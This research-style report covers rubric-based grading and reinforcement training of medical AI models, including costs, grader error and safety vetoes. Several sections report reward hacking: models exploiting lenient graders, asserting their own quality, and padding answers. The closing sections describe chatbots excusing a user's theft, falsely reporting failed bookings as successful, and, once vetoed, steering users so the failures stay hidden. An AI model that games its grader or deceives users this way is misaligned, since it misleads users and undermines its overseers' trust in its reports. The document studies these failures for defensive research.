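HealthBench is the main public source of medical rubrics. A comparison in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and whether the answer follows instructions.

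OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against the 60,896 physician verdicts described earlier. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report in *Health-SCORE* that the grader agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes, and never ranked in the bottom third. Borgohain and Mariathas report a balanced F1 of 0.709 for the grader.

Those verdicts cover only 34 general criteria, which recur across many conversations. Most HealthBench criteria apply to one conversation, so the check gives little direct evidence about them. The *JHealthBench-L* comparison with doctors partly fills this gap, because it used criteria written for individual cases.

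### Do physicians have to write the rubric?

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether an AI could write the criteria too. They trained a small language model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and training favoured the higher-scoring answers. They then tested the model on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations, using the physicians' criteria.

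Some of the AI-written rubrics drew on a reference answer, which stood in for expert guidance. The table shows the final HealthBench scores for training with and without these references:

| What the grader used | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric, just a rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by an AI | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%. Compared with using a rating alone, adding either a rubric or a reference answer raised the result by about eight percentage points, and adding both raised it by twelve. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave only 20.4%, so how the developer used the experts' work mattered more than whether experts wrote the criteria.

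The difference between 34.8% and 35.9% is too small to show that AI-written rubrics are better. A run in another of the paper's experiments scored 37.2% with what appears to be the same recipe as the 35.9% run. The value of reference answers is also uncertain, because rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without them gave 34.2%, almost as much as the physicians' rubrics.

In these runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of marking each criterion and adding up the points. The results are therefore better evidence for training on rubrics in general than for the scoring formula.

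### Where expert time helps most

If a language model can turn a good answer into criteria, an expert's time may be better spent writing or correcting the answer. Experts should also look closely at the penalties and weights. One AI-written rubric from Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

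The rubric awards 5 points for the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining the caution, 3 for using the patient's data and 5 for lesser items. It deducts only 1 point for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. An answer that used the formula and data correctly, then recommended all 780 mEq with no warning, would get 7 of 22 points, or 0.32. If a physician raised the penalty to 10 points, that score would fall below zero.

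Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the AI-written penalties made no difference to the trained model's score. They suspect the penalties were too vague, since predicting a model's worst mistakes takes professional experience. The physicians' rubrics, which do include penalties, gave no higher score either. But HealthBench scores are averages, so a rare dangerous answer would barely change them.

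Hisada and colleagues recorded what specialists changed in AI-drafted criteria. The specialists accepted the AI's version of 81% of criteria and rewrote only 4% from scratch. The AI tended to add conditions, while doctors deleted, split and reweighted criteria. Each case still took about an hour of work (30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of two reviewers), which would cost about $150 at a rate of $150 an hour.

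Experts can also comment on answers and let an AI write the rubrics. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026), 411 finance professionals compared AI-written business briefs and suggested improvements. Each comparison took two or three minutes, and participants earned $15 for ten comparisons. A language model used their comments to write rubrics and revise the briefs, and 100 other professionals rated the revised briefs higher than the originals.

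When the model saw only which brief the professionals had preferred, its revisions earned similar ratings overall. The written comments led to more finance-specific improvements, while the votes were better for removing irrelevant material. The final survey tested the briefs but not the rubrics, so it is unclear how well the rubrics would work for training. At $150 an hour, ten three-minute critiques would cost $75, the same as half an hour of rubric writing.

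### Reusing criteria across questions

Yang and colleagues used a set of reusable criteria instead of writing a rubric for every question. They took HealthBench's criteria for tasks such as writing clinical notes, used software to group those with similar meanings, and worked with experts to turn the groups into 29 criteria. One criterion is that an answer should not invent clinical information the user did not report. A language model selects the relevant criteria for each new question, usually 11 or 12.

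A small model trained this way scored 0.345 on the physicians' criteria for similar HealthBench tasks. It scored 0.321 with rubrics that an AI wrote separately for each question, and 0.278 with a single general instruction. The score fell to 0.051 when all 29 criteria applied to every question, so selecting the relevant ones was essential. The method also did well on a Chinese set of medical questions with its own criteria, so the gain did not come only from training on the principles behind the test.

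Yang and colleagues contrast the several weeks that two experts spent checking the 29 criteria with the 11 months over which 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the criteria came from those physicians' work. But a developer who already has a collection like HealthBench could save a lot. Even if two experts worked full time for four weeks at $150 an hour, they would cost $48,000, as much as 640 individual rubrics at $75 each. The developer could then use their criteria for any number of similar questions.

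General criteria are less precise. One of the 29 requires an answer to follow the latest guidelines, which helps only if the grader knows them. Another requires a combination therapy, which is right for only some illnesses. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found that the choice of AI grader mattered much more with generic rubrics than with specific ones. With a generic rubric, the grader has to rely on its own knowledge for the medical facts that a specific rubric would supply.

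General criteria are also easier to meet. Zheng and colleagues found that answers from 11 leading models met 60% of general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, but only 39% of criteria about the medical content of a particular case.

### Training the grader on physicians' verdicts

Zheng and colleagues put expert time into the grader as well as the rubrics. Their collection contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 unweighted criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 physician verdicts, then compared it with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts about other models' answers:

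| Grader | Balanced F1, first group | Balanced F1, second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
| Small model before training | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Small model after training | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two groups of physicians scored 0.772 against each other on average, so the trained grader matched either group better than the groups matched each other. GPT-5.1 was stricter than the physicians: it marked 37% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51% and 54%.

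The training and test answers came from different AI models, but apparently from the same 250 cases. The grader may therefore have learned how physicians apply those particular criteria, and could do worse on new questions. The labels are also expensive. The roughly 58,000 verdicts, including those set aside for tuning, are equivalent to reviewing about 1,900 answers against 30 criteria each, which would cost about $48,000 at $25 per answer.

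### When does a rubric pay for itself?

A rubric is expensive to write but cheap to apply with an AI grader. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, paid $236.69 for 129,770 AI gradings, or about $0.002 each. At that rate, grading one answer against 11 criteria, the median in HealthBench, would cost about $0.02.

Suppose the rubric takes 30 minutes of expert time, or $75. For *n* answers to the same question, rubric grading costs 75 + 0.02*n* dollars and direct expert review costs 25*n*. The two are equal at

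*n* = 75 / (25 − 0.02) ≈ 3.00

The rubric is thus very slightly more expensive for three answers and cheaper from the fourth.

| Answers to one question | Rubric and AI grader | Direct expert review | Lay ratings at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75.02 | $25 | $0.50 |
| 4 | $75.08 | $100 | $2 |
| 16 | $75.32 | $400 | $8 |
| 160 | $78.20 | $4,000 | $80 |

Rubrics suit training on a fixed set of questions. With 16 answers per question, as in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, a rubric costs less than a fifth as much as direct review. After ten passes through the questions, it also costs slightly less than lay ratings. Rubrics make less sense for live traffic, where a developer might pay $75 to grade one answer to a question that nobody asks again.

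The number of answers needed to break even depends heavily on how long the rubric takes to write. At $150 an hour, a rubric that takes 17.7 minutes, the average in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, costs $44 and pays for itself with the second answer. Physicians for *ClinConsensus* spent 8 to 16 hours on each case, though this included writing the case itself. At the same hourly rate, breaking even would take about 50 to 100 answers.

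Expert-written rubrics for 3,500 questions would cost $262,500 at $75 each, so most of the possible savings come from having an AI draft the criteria or reusing criteria across questions.

An expert who reads an answer can object to anything in it, while an AI grader checks only for what is on the rubric. A developer could also have an expert read one of the 16 answers, which would raise the cost to about $100 per question, a quarter of the cost of having experts review all 16.

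### Clearer wording does not settle whose meaning counts

Han and Kim tested whether rewriting a criterion more clearly helps when AI graders disagree about it, using five graders from three companies. They had a language model clarify the criteria on which the graders disagreed most, without showing it any human ratings. For comparison, the model rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

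On news summaries, the graders' agreement with each other rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Rewriting the other criteria had almost no effect. The graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change in either case. A vague criterion has several possible meanings, and the language model had no information about which one the experts intended, so its rewrite could lead all five graders to the same wrong interpretation.

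On HealthBench, the rewriting had no detectable effect on either kind of agreement. This was a weak test, because the model rewrote only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the test items. On a third set, made up of everyday conversations, any changes were too small to count under the rules Han and Kim had set in advance.

Disagreement between graders still helps find criteria that need attention. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels, or the original instructions, to decide what those criteria should mean. For a medical rubric, this could simply mean asking the physician who wrote it.

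An AI grader can also reverse its verdict when a criterion is worded negatively. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer consisting of a question failed this criterion, then marked it as met. A developer can avoid some of these reversals by describing the unwanted behaviour directly and giving it negative points, as in the ibuprofen example.

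### Errors that no criterion covers

Suppose the cautious answer about ibuprofen also recommended acetaminophen at ten times the safe dose. That dose could badly poison the patient, but none of the six criteria mentions the dose of acetaminophen. The score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 because the answer now suggests an alternative.

Farrow and colleagues tested for this failure by inserting one error at a time into otherwise unchanged medical answers. The errors, which they chose without looking at the rubrics, included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented evidence. On HealthBench and two other medical collections, the original and altered answers often received the same score. In one case, a dose a hundred times too high made no real difference to the score.

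Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment.

Criteria that state specific facts catch the most errors. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues removed those criteria from detailed rubrics. The share of the hardest pairs with tied scores then rose from 4% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error helped, as did having an AI check an answer's claims against retrieved sources. But someone has to anticipate the error types, and both methods also flagged some of the original answers.

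### Guidance that dates or does not travel

A rubric keeps rewarding the advice that was correct when the expert wrote it, even after medical guidance changes. Hisada and colleagues point to Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure and its changing rules on catch-up vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. A model trained on outdated criteria will learn to give the old advice.

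A developer who watches only average scores can miss how much a rubric's wording affects individual grades. When Hisada's team adapted HealthBench criteria to Japan, models' average scores rose by only 0.027 and their ranking barely changed. But when the team regraded the same answers, 17.7% of verdicts changed on the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% on the unchanged ones. The score for one Claude answer about chest pain rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

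The budget should therefore include rubric maintenance. If an expert spent five minutes checking each of 3,500 rubrics, a yearly review would cost about $44,000. It would be cheaper to record which guideline each criterion relies on and review only the affected criteria when a guideline changes.

### Judgement that experts do not write down

Experts also know things that are hard to put into a rubric. The finance professionals in the study by Ling and colleagues valued brevity, but the right length for a brief depended on the question, so they couldn't express their preference as a word limit. Similarly, a doctor decides which of ten true warnings a frightened patient needs to hear first.

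A long checklist can reward answers for including points that a doctor would leave out. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the *ClinConsensus* cases, other physicians judged that those answers met only 34% of the criteria. The AI models met 40% to 52% on the full collection, even with the strict GPT-5.1 grader. The models may have given better answers, but the doctors may also have left out points they considered obvious or unimportant. The scores don't show which explanation is right.

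More precise criteria would probably not capture all of this judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench and found that differences between criteria explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

A grader that reads the rubric but gives one overall rating can weigh such things more freely. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, though developers have a harder time seeing why an answer received its score.

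## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a rubric grader?

Training against a rubric can fail because the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. In the ibuprofen example from the previous section, the first failure would occur if the grader awarded the 8 points for advising against ibuprofen when an answer only said to be careful with painkillers. The second occurred when the rubric deducted no points for an acetaminophen overdose.

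Both failures do more harm in training than in testing, because training makes whatever scores well more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately and found that a better grader greatly reduces the first but does not prevent the second.

### Measuring grader error

Mahmoud's team trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical questions with AI-written rubrics. They ran the training twice, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, regraded the answers. Judged by the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and the strong grader 4.8%.

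To follow these errors through training, the team compared the grader's verdicts every 25 steps and picked out the criteria it had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = points for new credits that the whole panel rejects / points for all new credits

Suppose the model's answers start earning 10 points for warning about bleeding, 6 for suggesting another painkiller and 4 for listing danger signs. If the bleeding warning is the only credit that the whole panel rejects, the rate is 10/20 = 50%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as legitimate if even one panel member accepts it.

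In medicine, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. In science, it rose from 63% to 75% with the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% with the strong one. When the team repeated the weak-grader medical run with models 2 and 4.5 times as large, the rate again rose by about 25 percentage points.

Scores on HealthBench, which neither grader had influenced, also diverged. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The weak grader's scores kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only those would have seen no reason to stop training.

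### How graders give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some of them. For example, an answer warns about bleeding but leaves out the required explanation.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The grader infers something that the answer never states, such as advice to call the prescriber.
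- **Imprecise matches (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic but makes a different claim, such as warning about an upset stomach instead of bleeding.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first kind, since the grader would then have to decide credit for each part separately.

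In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether graders give credit only when an answer contains the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may have missed some relevant content, but that is unlikely to explain rates this high.

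A model can learn to earn credit by asserting that its answer is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found such claims in 75% of one model's answers to science questions. When the same grader was told to ignore unsupported claims, the model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second model, prepared differently before the same kind of training, made such claims in under 2% of its answers, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The first model was initially trained to imitate answers from a teacher model that had been told to maximize the rubric score, and it may have picked up the habit at that stage.

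### A higher score for a worse answer

The second failure appeared even with the strong grader. Mahmoud's team had the three panel models compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Of the 432 questions with a clear winner both ways, there were 304 where the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

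The panel's ratings without the rubric show what changed:

| Quality, rated 1–7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The model's answers nearly tripled in length during training, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the rubrics award points. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. Adding another claim could therefore earn points, while a false claim seldom lost any. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

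HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on correctness and on things to avoid. The trained model's answers to HealthBench questions also grew less. Their overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points, but it fell even as the HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. HealthBench can reveal a grader's mistakes, as it did in the weak run, but it also uses rubrics, so it can miss the same things.

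### Missing criteria or the way points add up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal but attributes it to adding up points. When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the most important advice by earning easier points elsewhere. After training on such a sum, a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

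The researchers then grouped the training criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only when the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the second score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score worked slightly better, at 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter brought the score to only 27.1, so length alone does not explain the loss.

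Suppose the items in the ibuprofen rubric are grouped. The bleeding warning, the advice to avoid ibuprofen and the penalty for calling it safe form one group worth 28 points. The alternative painkiller and the signs of bleeding form a second group worth 10, and plain language is worth 2. The cautious answer then earns 30 of 40 points, or 0.75, and the permissive one earns 12, or 0.30. Simple addition gave them 0.67 and 0.40, so grouping widens the gap from 0.27 to 0.45.

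The two explanations can both be true. Grouping prevents some trade-offs but cannot penalize an error that no criterion mentions, and the best grouped version still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. A language model does the grouping only once, so this step adds little to the cost, though the researchers did not measure whether grading became more expensive.

### What can a panel of AI models establish?

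No human expert compared the answers in either reversal. Mahmoud's team did check the models on its panel against about 3,200 verdicts from medical experts on other answers. The panel members had balanced F1 scores of 0.797 to 0.809, while the strong training grader scored 0.802 and the weak one 0.763. The strong grader therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members did.

The panel is good evidence that the weak run went worse than the strong one, because the same three models judged both. It is weaker evidence that a physician would reject 65% of the new credits, partly because the expert verdicts were on answers by GPT-4 models. Those models had not been trained against either grader, and their answers may have been easier to judge.

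Models on a panel can also share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed details from patients' questions and asked four AI judges and two independent clinicians whether the answers showed enough caution. The judges approved 66% to 84% of 50 answers, while the clinicians approved 52% and 70%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three AI judges was less accurate than the best single judge on every test set.

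AI judges often favour long answers, which makes the panel's preference for the original model's shorter ones more convincing. But Mahmoud's team had told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which may have skewed the result. Without a rubric, judges can also disagree widely. In the science part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1% of pairs and another in about 90%.

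Some panels of AI judges agree well with experts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), an AI panel agreed with the main expert panels more closely than a second group of human experts did, although the second group scored only 30 cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking judges against physicians on each criterion. A developer could use an AI panel to monitor training and reserve expert review for the criteria on which the panel has proved unreliable.

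Experiments with a known right answer don't need a panel. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a program could check every answer exactly, and training against an over-generous grader lowered the true score in every run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader a known bias by adding a bonus for a superficial feature. A model trained with the normal grader scored 47.4 on HealthBench, while one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8.

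The model exploited the planted bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. A short trial run may therefore look safe only because it ends before exploitation starts.

### Stronger graders

A stronger grader mainly reduces grader error. In medicine, it also roughly halved the decline in overall quality that judges saw when they assessed responses without a rubric.

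The extra cost can be large because training needs so many gradings. Mahmoud's medical run required about a million, with 12,519 questions, 16 answers to each and five passes through the data. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists prices per million tokens of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output with GPT-4o-mini, and $3 and $15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If each grading uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the run costs about $1,000 with the first model and $24,000 with the second. The difference would pay for about 900 expert judgements.

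A less expensive grader may be good enough. GPT-5-mini agreed with Mahmoud's panel on 91.0% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-20B on 90.4%, close to the strong grader's 92.1%. Checking a few inexpensive models against expert verdicts before training could save more than the check costs.

### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when a weak grader has stopped teaching anything useful. They show the model the rubric and have it write answers. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

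gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria unprompted. When the gap stops closing, further training is probably wasted. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's.

In the weak-grader medical runs, stopping at that point left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best. Relying on the training grader's score left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. Each check requires generating 3,000 new answers but no grading, so the added cost is modest.

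This signal helps limit the damage from grader error, but it cannot detect what the rubric omits, because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric. In the strong-grader run, it kept improving even though the panel, when judging without the rubric, preferred the original model's answers.

### Changing the criteria at every step

Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The grader uses the same remaining criteria for every answer to a question, so the scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is kept, while a good answer scores well whichever criteria remain.

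Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results. For their largest model, dropping about half the criteria had these effects:

| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, with dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average score late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
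| Criteria credited only by the weak grader | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak, so a developer who stops training at the right time would gain little from dropout. Results for smaller models were less consistent, and each setting had only one training run. Dropping similar criteria together helped further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

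Dropout, which removes rubric criteria at random, requires no extra grading, so trying it adds almost no expense. It addresses grader error but can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks.

### Asking the grader for evidence

A grader that has to quote the relevant text should be less likely to give credit for missing content. Wang, Shi and colleagues required this in their final comparison. The grader had to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. They used this method only for evaluation, so they did not test whether it improves training.

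Fan and Yoon did use evidence in training. Their grader gives three scores for each criterion and uses the lowest: whether the answer meets the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Their full method, which also revises the rubric during training, raised accuracy scores on the hardest HealthBench questions by 2.5 to 3.2 points over training with an ordinary grader. Removing the evidence checks from one model's training lowered its score by 1.2 points. But the same model scored slightly higher when trained with a different algorithm that had no evidence checks (13.3) than with the full method (13.0).

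The cost depends on how much more the grader writes. An extra 1,000 tokens per grading would add $600 per million gradings at GPT-4o-mini's price and $15,000 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Quotations mainly address grader error, since they cannot add a criterion missing from the rubric.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Fixing omissions requires changing the rubric itself. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find them before training begins. One language model tries to write a poor answer that still earns full marks. If a second model confirms that the answer has a serious flaw, a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. The process runs for up to seven rounds. It also tightens vague criteria, which may prevent some grader errors.

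The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the flawed answer. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain did not come from longer checklists.

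This is a one-time cost for each rubric. If each round takes six model calls at one cent each, seven rounds cost 42 cents per rubric, or about $1,500 for 3,500 rubrics, compared with $262,500 for expert-written ones.

The training tests covered general chat, where a language model can recognize many flaws by itself. In medicine, the model that confirms flaws might overlook a missed drug interaction for the same reason the rubric's author did. A physician could review the flawed answers instead, at $7.50 for three minutes' work on each.

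## What does a safety veto stop, and what does it let through?

A safety veto blocks an answer no matter how high its satisfaction score is, much as a minimum expert score would. The safety term in Meta's heart experiment was only a penalty, so enough hearts could outweigh it.

A veto also doesn't distinguish between degrees of risk. If it blocks every reply with more than a 10% chance of causing serious harm, a reply with a 9% chance passes just as a harmless one does. Among the replies that pass, satisfaction ratings alone determine which ones the policy learns to write.

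### Where a developer can block

A developer can apply a veto at three points:

- **A training example.** The developer discards a conversation before training on it. There is no hurry, so experts can take part. But discarding a bad answer only withholds its thumbs up, and does not teach the policy that the answer was bad.
- **An answer before the user sees it.** This protects the user directly, but the check has only seconds to run.
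- **A model release.** One decision covers every answer the model would have given, and experts can spend weeks on it. It also holds back the model's good answers along with the bad ones.

For live answers, the risk of harm also depends on what the chatbot does after a block. Suppose a screen catches 90% of harmful drafts and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. On one difficult question, 95% of the policy's drafts are harmful. If the chatbot declines to answer after a block, 9.5% of the people who ask will get a harmful answer. If it keeps writing new drafts until one passes, 66% will, because most of the drafts that pass are harmful. Redrafting is safe only on questions where most of the policy's drafts are harmless.

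### What a screen costs

Now suppose the same screen checks a million answers, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. It flags 900 of these and 19,980 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Expert review of all 20,880 flagged answers at $25 each costs $522,000. Only 4.3% of the flagged answers are harmful, so the cost is $580 per harmful answer found. The other 100 harmful answers pass without review.

So few flags are real because acceptable answers outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The table shows what happens when the developer improves one part of the screen:

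| Screen | Flags | Cost of expert review | Flags that are real | Harmful answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20,880 | $522,000 | 4.3% | 100 |
| Catches 99% of harmful answers | 20,970 | $524,250 | 4.7% | 10 |
| Wrongly flags 0.2% instead of 2% | 2,898 | $72,450 | 31% | 100 |
| Second screen, equally accurate, rechecks the flags | 1,210 | $30,250 | 67% | 190 |

A better catch rate saves lives, but of the two improvements, only fewer false alarms save money. A second screen by an AI judge at five cents a check would add only about $1,000, which would be a bargain if the two screens made independent mistakes, as the last row assumes. But AI models often make the same mistakes, and a second screen that repeated the first one's false alarms would remove few of them.

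The 20,880 reviews would take 3,480 hours at ten minutes each. If a million answers were one day's traffic, the developer would need 435 experts working eight-hour days, and users would still have to wait for their answers. So a veto on live answers has to be automatic in nearly all cases. If the screen blocks everything it flags, it withholds about 22 acceptable answers for every harmful one it stops.

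Expert reviewers also make mistakes. The Japanese comparison of doctors and AI graders suggested that a single doctor gets about 14% of verdicts wrong. At that rate, experts would release 126 of the 900 harmful answers and block about 2,800 acceptable ones, so nearly four in five blocked answers would be acceptable. Experts would probably make fewer mistakes on obviously safe answers, but even a low error rate can wrongly block many answers when almost everything they review is acceptable.

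### Four vetoes on training data

The arithmetic above treats the chatbot's answers as fixed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the chatbot trains on the answers a veto lets through.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, now old model, in four kinds of conversation. In the first, people with problems such as gambling or drug use talked to a therapy chatbot. In the second, a chatbot tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked about politics.

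Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the policy trained on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

Without a veto, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medicine from work to sell was only borrowing. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

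Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations before each round of training, and tried four versions of the veto:

- GPT-4o-mini judged whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful, and the team discarded the conversation if it was.
- GPT-4o-mini made the same judgement with a written set of principles to apply.
- GPT-4o-mini rated the harm from 1 to 5, and the team discarded anything above 2.
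- GPT-4o-mini judged harm as in the first version, but the team kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting, and the benefits of the five-point scale and the negative examples did not add up when the two were combined. In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users were then less likely to discover the failure and leave a bad rating.

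This setting favoured the veto model, which could see that the booking had failed. Its instructions said that the user could not see this and listed hiding errors as an example of deception. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, did the labelling that revealed the steering. It could apparently recognize the behaviour when asked about it specifically, but often missed it when asked in general whether the chatbot had done harm. A developer could add a specific question for each trick that experts discover, but the first cases would still get through.

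### Why training favours what the veto misses

For example, suppose that 98% of a chatbot's replies about failed bookings are honest, 1% are plain lies and 1% steer the user away. Users like both kinds of dishonesty, so without a veto, each round of training makes lies four times as common relative to honest replies, and steering three times as common. Now suppose a veto removes 95% of the lies from the training data but only 10% of the steering. This cuts the growth factor for lies to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, so they die out, but it only cuts the factor for steering to 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so steering keeps spreading.

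| Replies | At the start | After five rounds, no veto | After five rounds, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98% | 7% | 41% |
| Plain lies | 1% | 75% | almost none |
| Steering | 1% | 18% | 59% |

The veto cuts the dishonest share from 93% to 59%. But steering is more than three times as common with the veto as without it, because it no longer competes with lies. The veto also becomes less accurate as training continues. It catches about half of the dishonest replies at the start but only a tenth after five rounds, although the veto itself is unchanged. The 90% catch rate in the cost calculation would likewise apply only to the version of the chatbot on which the developer measured it.

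In the therapy and political conversations, harm got past the veto in a second way. GPT-4o-mini did remove most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder than the policy's usual output, but the policy still learned to behave harmfully from these borderline cases. If the best-rated replies that pass always indulge the user a little more, the policy can learn to indulge users in general, far more than the veto would allow.

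Using vetoed conversations as negative examples trains the policy to avoid them, which discarding them does not. But it can only discourage behavior that the veto catches, so the steering would spread in the same way.

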